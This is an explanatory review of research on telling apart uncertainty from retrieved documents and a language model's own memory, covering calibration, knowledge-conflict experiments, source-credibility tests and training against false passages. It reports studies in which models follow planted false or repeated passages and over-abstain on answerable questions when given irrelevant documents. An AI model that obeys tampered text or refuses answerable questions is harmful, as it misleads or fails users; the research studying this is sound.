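# Separating doubt about sources from doubt about a language model's own memory

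## What are the two kinds of doubt, and why tell them apart?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Training stores many facts in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the model can answer many questions without looking anything up. Many systems also search the web or a document collection and add the pages they find to the prompt, the text given to the model. An answer from such a system can be uncertain because the pages may be wrong or because the model's recall may be wrong. Many methods estimate how uncertain an answer is overall, but far fewer identify which of the two causes the uncertainty.

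Suppose a user asks a model what year a certain bridge opened. The model first answers without any document. The system then finds a web page that says the bridge opened in 1936, and asks the model again with the page in the prompt. The following probabilities of the possible answers are invented for illustration.

| Opening year | No document | With the web page |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
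| 1936 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Any other year | 0.20 | 0.05 |

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) uses the term parametric knowledge for what a model learns in training and stores in its weights, or more plainly, its memory. In practice, memory is what the model can answer with no document in the prompt. Its answer in that case is called its closed-book answer, which for the bridge is 1932. Contextual knowledge is what the model takes from text in the prompt, here the year on the web page. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system looks up documents and gives them to the model with the question. A knowledge conflict occurs when memory and a document disagree, as they do about the bridge, or when two documents disagree.

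Memory doubt is uncertainty about whether what the model recalls is true. The closed-book answer is an example, since the model gives 1932 a probability of 0.70 and other answers 0.30. Source doubt is uncertainty about whether the supplied evidence is true, relevant or reliable. The web page might repeat an old mistake or describe a different bridge with the same name.

The two kinds of doubt call for different remedies. If the doubt concerns the model's memory, the sensible step is to look the fact up. If it concerns a page already retrieved, another search that returns five copies of that page adds nothing, and the system needs a better source, such as the bridge authority's records or a newspaper from the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), makes a similar distinction: missing knowledge calls for more retrieval, while a conflict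 between memory and retrieved evidence calls for comparing the sources or escalating the question. Some systems already search when confidence is low. FLARE, which the survey describes, drafts the next sentence and retrieves documents if the probability of any token (a word or piece of a word) in the draft falls below a threshold. Once the prompt contains a page, however, a low probability may come from a conflict between that page and a firm memory, and more searching is then not obviously the right response.

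With the page in the prompt, the model gives 1936 a probability of 0.80. The answer comes mostly from the page, because the model gave that year only 0.10 from memory alone. The model still gives 1932 a probability of 0.15, but we can't tell from these probabilities what it is unsure about. The page could look unreliable, or the model could be giving its own recollection some weight against any page, however good.

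### Measures of uncertainty

A language model produces text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, and a low product signals uncertainty. This method takes little compute, but it requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and it gives long answers lower scores just because they are long. It also underrates good answers when a question has several of them. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) give the example in *Why Don't You Know?* of a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. If the model spreads its probability evenly over N equally good answers, each gets only 1/N, so a good answer looks uncertain.

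Another method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and see how much the answers vary. Entropy measures this variation as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each distinct answer. It is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread out. If "any other year" counts as a single answer, the entropy for the bridge is 1.16 bits without the page and 0.88 bits with it. The entropy falls even though the model reversed its answer based on a single web page.

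Free-form answers need a further step, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model can judge. This leaves out doubt about phrasing, which token-level measures mix with doubt about the answer itself, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains. Semantic entropy can't detect the error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and Goloburda and colleagues warn that any method that relies on agreement will score such self-consistent errors as certain.

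**Stated confidence.** The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, including those whose internal probabilities are unavailable, but the wording of the request may affect the number. The number also tends to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found that their stated confidence averaged 88%, while they were right 79% of the time. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

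**Calibration.** A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the share of its answers that are right, so that of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

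ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 60% confidence for another 100, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how one groups the answers into bins. A low ECE can also be uninformative. A model that is right 79% of the time and states 79% for every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. For these reasons, some researchers prefer the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to score 15 models on 200 four-choice questions. Five scored worse than they would have by guessing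 at random and stating 25% each time.

A model can be poorly calibrated even when the evidence is in front of it. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked several models about values in images of charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol got 97.1% of the answers right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84.3%, but a reader could not have seen that gap from their average stated confidence, which was 97.9% and 97.8% respectively.

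Even a well-calibrated confidence score doesn't show whether the doubt is about the sources or the model's own memory. If a model states 80% for answers like 1936 and is right four times in five, it is well calibrated whether its errors come from bad pages or bad recall. Some evidence also suggests that a single score becomes less useful when doubt has mixed causes. Goloburda and colleagues built 539 matched triplets of questions. In each triplet, one version had a single right answer, one accepted any of several, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. For every kind of measure they compared, uncertainty correlated most strongly with answer quality when the model's own lack of knowledge was the only problem, and less strongly when the other question types were included.

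### Truth, support and influence

An answer can also be judged on factuality, meaning whether it is true, and on faithfulness to the context, meaning whether the supplied documents support it. If the web page in the prompt gives 1936 as the year the bridge opened, the answer 1936 is faithful whether or not the page is right. If the bridge actually opened in 1932, the answer 1936 is false, and a model that answered 1932 from memory would be correct but unfaithful. Which error is worse depends on the task, since someone who wants a summary of the page wants 1936 even if the date is wrong.

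Support differs from influence. Support is a relation between texts, in which the document states or implies the claim. Influence is causal, meaning that the answer would have been different without the document. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, cite a simple test for support, which is whether a person would accept the sentence "According to P, s" for a source P and a statement s. They call the search for supporting sources corroborative attribution and the search for influential ones contributive attribution, and they complain that separate research fields have used the word "attribution" for both. Their discussion of influence is mostly about training data. *ContextCite* (2024) applies the same distinction to passages in the prompt.

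A page can support a model's answer without influencing it, or the reverse. If a model is already nearly certain from memory that the answer is 1936, a page with that year on it supports the answer but doesn't change it, and a citation to that page can still be correct. Another page might mention only that the toll road leading to the bridge opened in 1936. If the model misread that page and answered 1936, the page would have influenced the answer without supporting it.

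In the removal test, we run the model again without the document to see whether its answer changes. For the bridge, removing the page changes the leading answer from 1936 back to 1932, so the page caused the switch to 1936.

### Why the textbook division does not fit

Statistics has an older division of uncertainty, which may or may not match the one between doubt about sources and doubt about a model's own memory. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, dice) is noise in the world, which no further information can remove. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more information can reduce. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the aleatoric kind with a fair coin, where no extra training data or context can make a prediction of heads right more than 50% of the time.

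The bridge, by contrast, opened in a particular year, and nothing about that year is random. Memory doubt about it is a lack of knowledge, and so is source doubt, because checking the page against good records would show whether it was right. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in RAG systems, lists retrieval noise, poorly matched pages and selective attention to partial evidence as new sources of epistemic uncertainty. The textbook division therefore classes most memory doubt and most source doubt as epistemic. But if the opening ceremony and the first traffic fell in different years, and the user did not specify which one counts, some of the spread in the answers comes from the question's ambiguity, a kind that Lin and colleagues class as aleatoric.

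Lin and colleagues also describe noisy search results as aleatoric from the system's current point of view, which seems to contradict *URAG*. But they add that the system can sometimes reduce this noise by checking a result against another source, which blurs the boundary. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) go further in *Position*. At any fixed moment in a conversation, the remaining uncertainty looks irreducible, but if the system can still retrieve a document or ask the user something, the same uncertainty is reducible. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that even with the coin, someone who knew its full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. The distinction between source doubt and memory doubt is more stable, because whether the web page is reliable and whether the model recalls the year correctly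 remain separate questions whatever the system can do next.

The standard calculation can also mislabel a deployed language model's uncertainty. It compares the predictions of many plausible versions of a model, counts their disagreement as epistemic, and counts the average spread within each version as aleatoric. A deployed model is a single version, so, as Lin and colleagues note, the epistemic term is zero and all the uncertainty is counted as aleatoric, even when the cause is missing knowledge. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) reaches the corresponding result for semantic entropy, which equals the aleatoric term for a given model. The calculation would therefore wrongly count the closed-book spread over 1932, 1936 and other years as noise in the world.

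Having several versions of a model may not help much either. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments with a wide range of methods in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice they measured nearly the same thing. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and Lee, 2026) keeps the textbook terms for RAG, but to make them work it represents internal and external knowledge separately and adds a measure of the conflict between them.

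Other researchers have dropped the division. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, divide uncertainty into ambiguous input, gaps in the model's knowledge, and randomness in decoding, the step that picks tokens from the model's probabilities. An ambiguous question calls for clarification, a knowledge gap for retrieval or more data, and decoding randomness for a different way of sampling. They measure each component by varying one thing, holding the rest fixed, and computing the semantic entropy of the answers. They use five paraphrases of the question to measure input ambiguity. To measure knowledge gaps, they use five versions of the model, each with a small set of additional weights from a separate training run. They measure decoding randomness by drawing five answers from the same model to the same question. The components overlap, and Taparia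 and colleagues do not claim that they add up to a total.

They then tested how well each score predicts wrong answers, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one (0.50 is chance). On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the decoding score reached 0.73 for the open model Llama 3 8B, and the input score reached 0.76 for Gemma 3 27B. The knowledge-gap score was at chance for both models, a poor result on a test of factual recall. This may reflect a flaw in the measurement, since five versions that differ only in the random seed of a brief training run probably share most of their gaps and can all agree on the same wrong answer. The input score may mostly reflect sensitivity to wording, because a paraphrase that preserves a question's meaning also preserves its ambiguity.

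None of these experiments gave the model retrieved documents. In this scheme, a knowledge gap is close to memory doubt, and retrieval is the remedy. The scheme has no component for the chance that the retrieved page is wrong.

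## What happens to a model's answer and confidence when a document contradicts its memory?

In the standard experiment on knowledge conflicts, researchers first record a model's closed-book answer to a question. They then ask the question again with a passage that states a different answer, and note whether the new answer matches the passage, the closed-book answer or neither. For example, if a model answers from memory that a bridge opened in 1932, researchers would give it the sentence "The bridge opened in 1936" and repeat the question.

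Unless a model is first asked the question without the document, its answer with the document is hard to interpret, because a model that never learned the fact has no memory for the document to contradict. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models and found that small ones almost never gave a book's true author when a sentence in the prompt named someone else. But the GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, couldn't name any of the authors without that sentence either, so their answers don't show that they favored the text over their memory.

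### Why early results disagreed

Two early experiments gave very different results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the right answer in each passage with a wrong name. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that argued for a wrong answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models ignored the passage about 47% of the time in the first experiment and switched to its answer about 96% of the time in the second.

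Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence. If someone swaps the name in a passage about a film director, the rest of the passage still describes the original director, and the mismatch makes the false name less plausible. The two experiments also used models from different generations, so coherence may not explain the whole gap. But Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar effect in the same models. When they replaced a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models followed the text more often, by a median of 19 percentage points.

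### What shifts the choice

Commercial models from early 2026 nearly always follow a single false sentence if nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. Jeripity Venkata put one before each of 450 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of widely varying popularity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In another version, the prompt was a conversation in which the model had already given its closed-book answer, and the next message began "New source disagrees" and repeated the false sentence. Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Jeripity Venkata interprets the drop as competition from a memory that the conversation has activated, but the new message also announces a disagreement, which may have contributed to the drop.

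In the conversation version, all five models that Jeripity Venkata tested kept their remembered answers more often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence on 84.6% of questions about subjects with the least-viewed Wikipedia pages and 53.8% of those about subjects with the most-viewed pages. When the false sentence stood alone before the question, popularity made little difference for four of the five models. Fouilhé and colleagues measured popularity by how often a country's name appears in ordinary text, and found a clear effect of this kind in 17 of their 31 models. The effect was absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, or that their frequency counts may not match the text the model learned from.

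Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models gave the memorized answer more often when a passage contradicted it. Across all the facts tested, the rank correlation between model size and reliance on memory was 0.53. Averaged over the models, the memorized answer was given 58% of the time for a country's official language, 30% for its capital, and 7% for a company's founder or headquarters. Part of this spread reflects what the models already knew. Languages and capitals were the only types of fact for which all but the smallest models recalled most of the answers without a passage.

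Jeripity Venkata cites work by Chen and colleagues (2022) in which models received 50 to 100 passages per question and gave a memorized answer less than 3.6% of the time. Text unrelated to the question can also change how often a model follows a false claim in the prompt. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the claim and the question, Pythia 2.8B followed the claim 93% of the time, up from 29%. Similar filler made some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models follow the claim less often.

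Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, reduced reliance on memory by an average of 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family but increased it by 20.9 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct models. The wording of the question had a larger effect. For Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the rate of memorized answers by 95 points, even though the false claim stayed the same. A single rate of "trust in documents" for a model therefore means little without the exact prompt used to measure it.

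Memory can also affect an answer without supplying it. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, while preserving the structure of the text and the reasoning each question required. All nine models did worse with the invented documents on reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details. The largest drop was 15.7 percentage points, for one small model on questions that required inference. Yet when models failed on an invented document, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Models seem to reason more easily about a document when its material is familiar. An experiment that only counts whether a model gives the document's answer or the remembered one would miss this effect.

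### What the model knew beforehand

A single closed-book answer is weak evidence of how firmly a model holds it. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes classifying a model's knowledge using 100 answers collected across 20 paraphrases of the same question. Knowledge is consistent if one answer is the most probable, conflicting if several answers tie for most probable and others are clearly less likely, and absent if no answer stands out. Consistent knowledge counts as correct if the favored answer is right, and conflicting knowledge counts as correct if the right answer is among those that tie. This gives five classes: consistent correct, conflicting correct, absent, conflicting wrong and consistent wrong.

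A sample of 100 answers never produces exact ties, so KScope uses a series of statistical tests. With three possible answers, they work as follows:

1. If significantly more than half of the responses are refusals or fall outside the possible answers, the knowledge is absent.
2. If the remaining answers don't differ significantly from an even three-way split, it is also absent.
3. Otherwise, a further set of tests checks whether two of the answers are jointly more likely than the remaining one, which KScope then drops.
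4. If one of the two remaining answers is significantly more frequent than the other, the knowledge is consistent. If not, it is conflicting.

Suppose the bridge question produced 70 answers of 1932, 10 of 1936 and 20 of other years, treated here as one option. The tests would drop 1936, show that 70 is significantly more than 20, and classify the model's knowledge as consistent. That knowledge would also be correct if the bridge did open in 1932.

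Entropy alone can't show whether a model is split between two answers or favors one. Xiao and colleagues point out that the probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 have almost the same entropy as 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, about 1.37 bits. The difference affects what kind of evidence would help, because a document that rules out one of the two leading answers would settle the matter in the first case.

Xiao and colleagues applied the tests to nine open models and four question sets, two of them medical, before and after adding a passage that supported the right answer. The passages raised the share of consistent correct knowledge for every model and question set. The gain was largest on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and smallest on questions about cancer treatments. The passages sometimes also raised the share of absent knowledge, as with the Gemma models on questions from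 Google searches, probably because the passages were long.

The passage features that predicted a successful correction were similar for most classes but different for consistent wrong knowledge, so correcting a firm false memory may take a different kind of passage. Memory doubt is also least useful as a warning in this class, because the model's wrong answers agree with each other. Every passage in the study supported the truth, so the results don't show how often a false passage would move a question out of the consistent correct class.

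### When the documents say nothing useful

Even passages that don't contradict a model's memory can stop the model from using it. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on well-known facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, using a small RAG system that puts three passages in each prompt. Each condition had 147 runs, covering 37 distinct questions. The model answered correctly in 83.7% of runs with no passages and in 77.6% with the passages the system retrieved. With three true but irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs.

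The instructions account for much of this. They limited the model to information in the passages and prescribed the reply "Not enough information" for questions the passages didn't answer, so that reply is correct when all the passages are irrelevant. In the closed-book runs, the model was instructed to use its own knowledge, so the comparison changed both the passages and the instructions. Fasolino acknowledges the mismatch and concludes that context under such an instruction replaces memory rather than competing with it. Measuring the effect of the passages alone would require a condition, missing from the study, in which the model sees the same irrelevant passages but can use its own knowledge.

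Post-training also affects whether a model answers from memory when it is given a document. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared the raw and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions that the model could answer without a document. When given one random document, the tuned version abstained on 97.6% of these questions, while the raw version abstained on 3.8% and still got 89.4% right. Instruction tuning may teach a model to treat a supplied document as the only permitted source, even when it could answer from memory. The effect varies between tuned models. With a random document, Llama 4 still correctly answered 38.8% of the questions it could answer without one, and Qwen3-Next-80B answered 33.9%.

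The problem mostly disappears once the prompt includes a helpful document. Tuned Gemma got 90.3% of the known trivia questions right when given all 20 retrieved documents, good and bad, almost the same as with one relevant document alone.

Fasolino's main experiment altered the retrieved passages to make them false by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a negation. The table groups the runs by how many of the three passages actually changed. The second column covers only runs in which the model answered correctly with the original passages, and the other percentages cover all runs.

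| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers repeating a false detail | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The model lost many more correct answers than it replaced with the planted falsehood. Much of this loss came from abstentions, but an abstention doesn't show that the model detected the tampering. The model also abstained whenever the passages were merely irrelevant, and 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false detail also declined to commit. The rows cover different mixes of questions, because a number can be changed only in a passage that contains one. Part of the increase may therefore come from which passages were easy to alter.

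### What documents do to confidence

A model that took the quality of its documents into account would be less confident when they were contradictory or useless. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested this by giving four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the top three Wikipedia passages for each question and asking for an answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%. Averaged over four sets of questions, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.409 to 0.583, depending on the model and the search method, which means that stated confidence and accuracy differed by more than 40 percentage points on average. There was no matching test without the passages, so these results don't show how much of the error came from retrieval.

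In a controlled experiment that better isolates the effect of the passages, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models a passage with the right answer, either alone or with two additional passages. When the additional passages supported a wrong answer, calibration became much worse but average confidence hardly changed. When they were irrelevant, average confidence went up. The models seem to have treated more text as more evidence, whatever it contained.

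Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, found a similar pattern in a measure computed from the model's raw scores for candidate tokens. They asked three open models questions under three conditions: with no passage, with a correct one, and with a misleading one written by another language model. For each condition they sampled 15 answers per question, and called a question mostly correct if more than 60% of the answers were right and mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty for a token is

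EU = K / Σ(a_k + 1)

where a_1 to a_K are the K highest raw scores. High scores count as strong evidence and make the uncertainty low.

Correct passages turned many wrong answers into right ones and lowered the models' uncertainty. Misleading passages led models to answer some questions mostly wrong that they had answered mostly right without a passage. The contradiction between passage and memory should have raised uncertainty on these questions, but uncertainty stayed low, and for Gemma 3 12B it became lower and more tightly concentrated than before. Users therefore couldn't rely on low uncertainty to tell whether a model had read a true or a false passage.

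There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The analysis selects questions on which the misleading passage changed most of the answers, and passages with such a strong effect may well produce confident errors. The measure also reflects how easy the next token is to predict from the prompt. If the prompt states that a certain person is president, the name is easy to predict, so a low score may mean only that the model is sure what the passage says and may carry no information about whether the passage is true. Zhou, Medina and Chawla also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and these usually detected wrong answers better than token scores did. But they reported those comparisons on general trivia, misconception and mathematics questions, not on the questions with misleading passages.

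Documents can also make a model too cautious. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, sorted questions by how reliably a model answered them without documents. They then supplied ten documents that resembled the question but didn't contain the answer. Without documents, Qwen 2.5 7B refused none of the questions it should have been able to answer, but it refused 35.5% of them when given ten unhelpful documents. When one of the ten was helpful, it again refused none.

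Calibration on the questions the models answered followed a similar pattern in English, but not in Chinese. On English questions, the Brier score (lower is better) for a confidence measure based on the entropy of sampled answers was 0.126 without documents, 0.305 with ten unhelpful ones, and 0.030 when one of the ten was helpful. On Chinese questions, which a different model answered, unhelpful documents barely changed the score.

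Zhou, Huang and colleagues propose a remedy that uses both kinds of answer. It measures the model's uncertainty without documents, U_LLM, and with them, U_RALM, and computes the change:

ΔU = U_RALM − U_LLM

A threshold on U_LLM indicates whether memory can support an answer, and a threshold on ΔU indicates how the documents changed the model's certainty. The system considers refusing only if memory and the documents together leave the answer unknown. For the original model, using this rule instead of a single uncertainty cutoff reduced refusals of answerable questions from 77.0% to 28.2% and raised overall accuracy from 43.7% to 52.3%. However, the main test used only prompts with ten unhelpful documents, so falling back on memory did no harm. In ordinary use, the same rule could discard a document that would have corrected a firm but mistaken memory.

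### Is following a false passage an error?

Whether a model should follow a passage depends on what the user asked for. Jeripity Venkata tested models on the same conflicts under two instructions. When the prompt told the models to answer only from the document, they gave the document's false answer nearly 100% of the time, as the instruction required. When it told them to use their own knowledge, they still gave the false answer between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, and those answers are clearly errors.

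In many conflict experiments, the prompt contains a false statement and a question but doesn't say where the statement came from or whether to believe it. A reader could reasonably take "The capital of Poland is London" as a premise to reason from, as in a puzzle. So if a model often answers in line with the false statement, that is only weak evidence that it would believe a false web page. The reported identity of a source can also affect whether the model follows the document or its memory.

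Always keeping the memorized answer would also fail, because facts change. In an example from Fouilhé and colleagues, a model trained before the 2026 men's football World Cup final will recall Argentina as champions, and a document reporting Spain's victory should overrule that memory. They also note that models need to withstand prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a document to manipulate the model. *Task Matters* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments that kept the underlying facts fixed and varied the task. Conflicts did little harm on tasks that required little knowledge but substantial harm on tasks that required a lot. Making a model rely more on the context helped in some cases and hurt in others. The study also warns that a language model used to grade answers may favor its own memory, which could distort the results of conflict experiments that use such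 graders.

When the instructions don't specify how to handle a conflict, often the most useful reply is to report that the page gives 1936 but other information points to 1932. Experiments that record only which of the two answers the model gave don't credit this reply. They also can't show whether a model that followed the page doubted it. A model might give 1936 because the page seemed reliable, or because the prompt seemed to require the page's answer.

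### Training models to resist bad passages

Liu and colleagues tried to make models balance documents and memory better by fine-tuning them on about 2,000 examples that followed three rules. The model should ignore irrelevant passages, and it should rely on memory if the passages contradict each other or if none of them helps. Before answering, the model judges whether each passage is useful, so a reader can connect low confidence to poor documents. In the controlled tests, training lowered the average calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.411 to 0.266 and gave smaller improvements for the other three models. The rule for contradictions mainly makes confidence more cautious and may leave a wrong answer uncorrected. It also replaces doubt about the sources with the model's doubt about its own memory, which helps only if the memory is good.

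*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trains the answers themselves, with a method called Knowledgeable-R1. It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group average more likely. Ordinary GRPO for RAG samples answers only with the passages in the prompt, so the model rarely tries its memorized answer when a passage contradicts it. Knowledgeable-R1 adds this option in three steps:

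1. The model answers some prompts without passages, and training rewards correct answers from memory.
2. It answers the same questions with passages, and training rewards correct use of them.
3. Training takes the answers from memory and scores them as responses to the prompt with passages. If an answer from memory does better than those based on the passages, the model becomes more likely to give it even when the passages are present.

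The third step keeps training from suppressing answers from memory, which often do worse because passages are usually helpful. Ordinary training would soon suppress these answers, so the method multiplies their negative scores by a factor β between 0.01 and 1, which it adjusts during training, and leaves their positive scores unchanged. The model can then still answer from memory when the passages are wrong.

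The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen 2.5 7B. Multi-hop questions require combining several facts, and single-hop questions require one.

| Passages and questions | Untrained, no passages | Untrained, with passages | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, multi-hop | 25.9 | 13.5 | 26.9 | 43.9 |
| False, single-hop | 32.3 | 11.3 | 26.0 | 29.4 |
| Correct, multi-hop | 27.7 | 65.7 | 77.6 | 75.1 |
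| Correct, single-hop | 31.7 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 80.9 |

With false passages, the gain over GRPO was 17 points on multi-hop questions and about 3 on single-hop ones. The gain was largest on questions the model could already answer without passages. On multi-hop questions of this kind, accuracy with false passages rose from 57.6% under GRPO to 89.6%.

When the passages are accurate, the method does no worse than the untrained model, and the abstract's claim of no degradation holds in that comparison. But ordinary GRPO did better than the method by 2.5 points on multi-hop questions with correct passages, and by 4.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Giving more weight to the second step during training closed this gap and kept most of the gain on false passages.

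Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often retrieval returns false passages. The multi-hop results imply that the share of false passage sets must exceed about 13% for Qwen, or about 24% for Llama, before Knowledgeable-R1 gives more correct answers overall than GRPO. Retrieval might reach those rates when searching the open web on disputed topics, but may never reach them in a well-kept archive.

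## Can a model or a system tell a reliable source from an unreliable one?

If a RAG system had a record of how often each source was right, it could follow a page that contradicts the model's memory when the page comes from a reliable source, and ignore it otherwise. But the sources a model prefers may not be the reliable ones. Researchers test a model's preferences by changing the name attached to a document and checking whether the answer changes. To measure a source's reliability, they have to compare its claims with the truth or a proxy for it.

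### Which sources models prefer

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models conflicting web pages on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and measured how often a model's answer agreed with each page. While that study focused on what the evidence said, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) kept the evidence the same and varied its source. It tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

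Each prompt contained two small tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers first left the tables unattributed, then named a source for each, and measured how far the probability of an answer moved:

preference for X = P(X's answer | sources named) − P(same answer | no sources named)

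Suppose a model sees two possible birth dates without sources and gives one a probability of 0.50. That probability rises to 0.65 when the date comes from a civil registry and the other comes from a social media user. The model's preference for the registry is therefore 15 percentage points. The test used 7,440 pairs of tables and presented each pair in both orders, since models tend to favor an answer based on its position.

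The facts were invented so that the models would have no memory of them and would have to answer from the documents. The sources were invented for a similar reason. If a model favored a real newspaper, the cause could be anything it had learned in training about that paper's politics, readers or past mistakes. A made-up "Herald" from a made-up town carries only the general associations of a newspaper. But an invented source has no track record, so the experiment can't show whether any of the preferences are justified.

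All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source to one without. When both claims had sources, the models overall ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

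These preferences don't show that a model doubts the source it rejects. Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered", which is the sensible choice when two equally plausible tables disagree and neither has a source. Most models rarely chose it. The average probability of choosing it ranged from 0.2% for two of the OLMo 2 models to 59.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B, and naming the sources changed this probability little for most models.

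A model's own ranking of sources also doesn't always match its behavior. The researchers asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, in 195 combinations of model and type of comparison. In 139, the stated preference had the same direction as the behavior and was significantly stronger, but in 38 it was significantly reversed.

### Repetition against authority

The models stopped preferring institutions when the less credible claim appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues tested three ways of setting a government agency against social media users and measured how much each shifted the models' preferences from a baseline of the agency against a single user.

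| How the prompt presents the users' claim | Average change (points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |

When the table appeared twice, all 13 models favored the social media claim, even if both copies came from the same user. When two users shared one table, the models still favored the agency. They responded to the wrong thing, since only the second user could add new evidence.

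Instructing the models to assess the credibility of sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a version of Gemma 3 4B so that its probabilities with a repeated table matched those of the original model without the repetition. Together with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when government and social media sources conflicted, although neither type of source had appeared in training. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have worked just as well in this artificial setting, but real documents rarely repeat each other so exactly. The models also had to answer without written reasoning, and might do better with it.

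### Authority against evidence

An anonymous source can cite a better study than a prestigious one does. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) varied the source's prestige and the quality of its evidence separately for 12 health claims. Four claims were clearly false, such as the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism, four exaggerated a real effect, and four were reasonable but too absolute. Each of four models first rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale. It then wrote a counter-claim to its own position, which the researchers presented back to it as coming from someone else. The supposed source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user (level 1) to the World Health Organization (level 4), and the supposed evidence ranged from a pilot study of 24 people (level 1) to a replicated randomized trial of 8,200 (level 4). The model then rated the original claim again.

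Their measure, trust elasticity, divides the shift toward the counter-claim by the strength of the attempt:

trust elasticity = shift in points / (authority level × evidence level)

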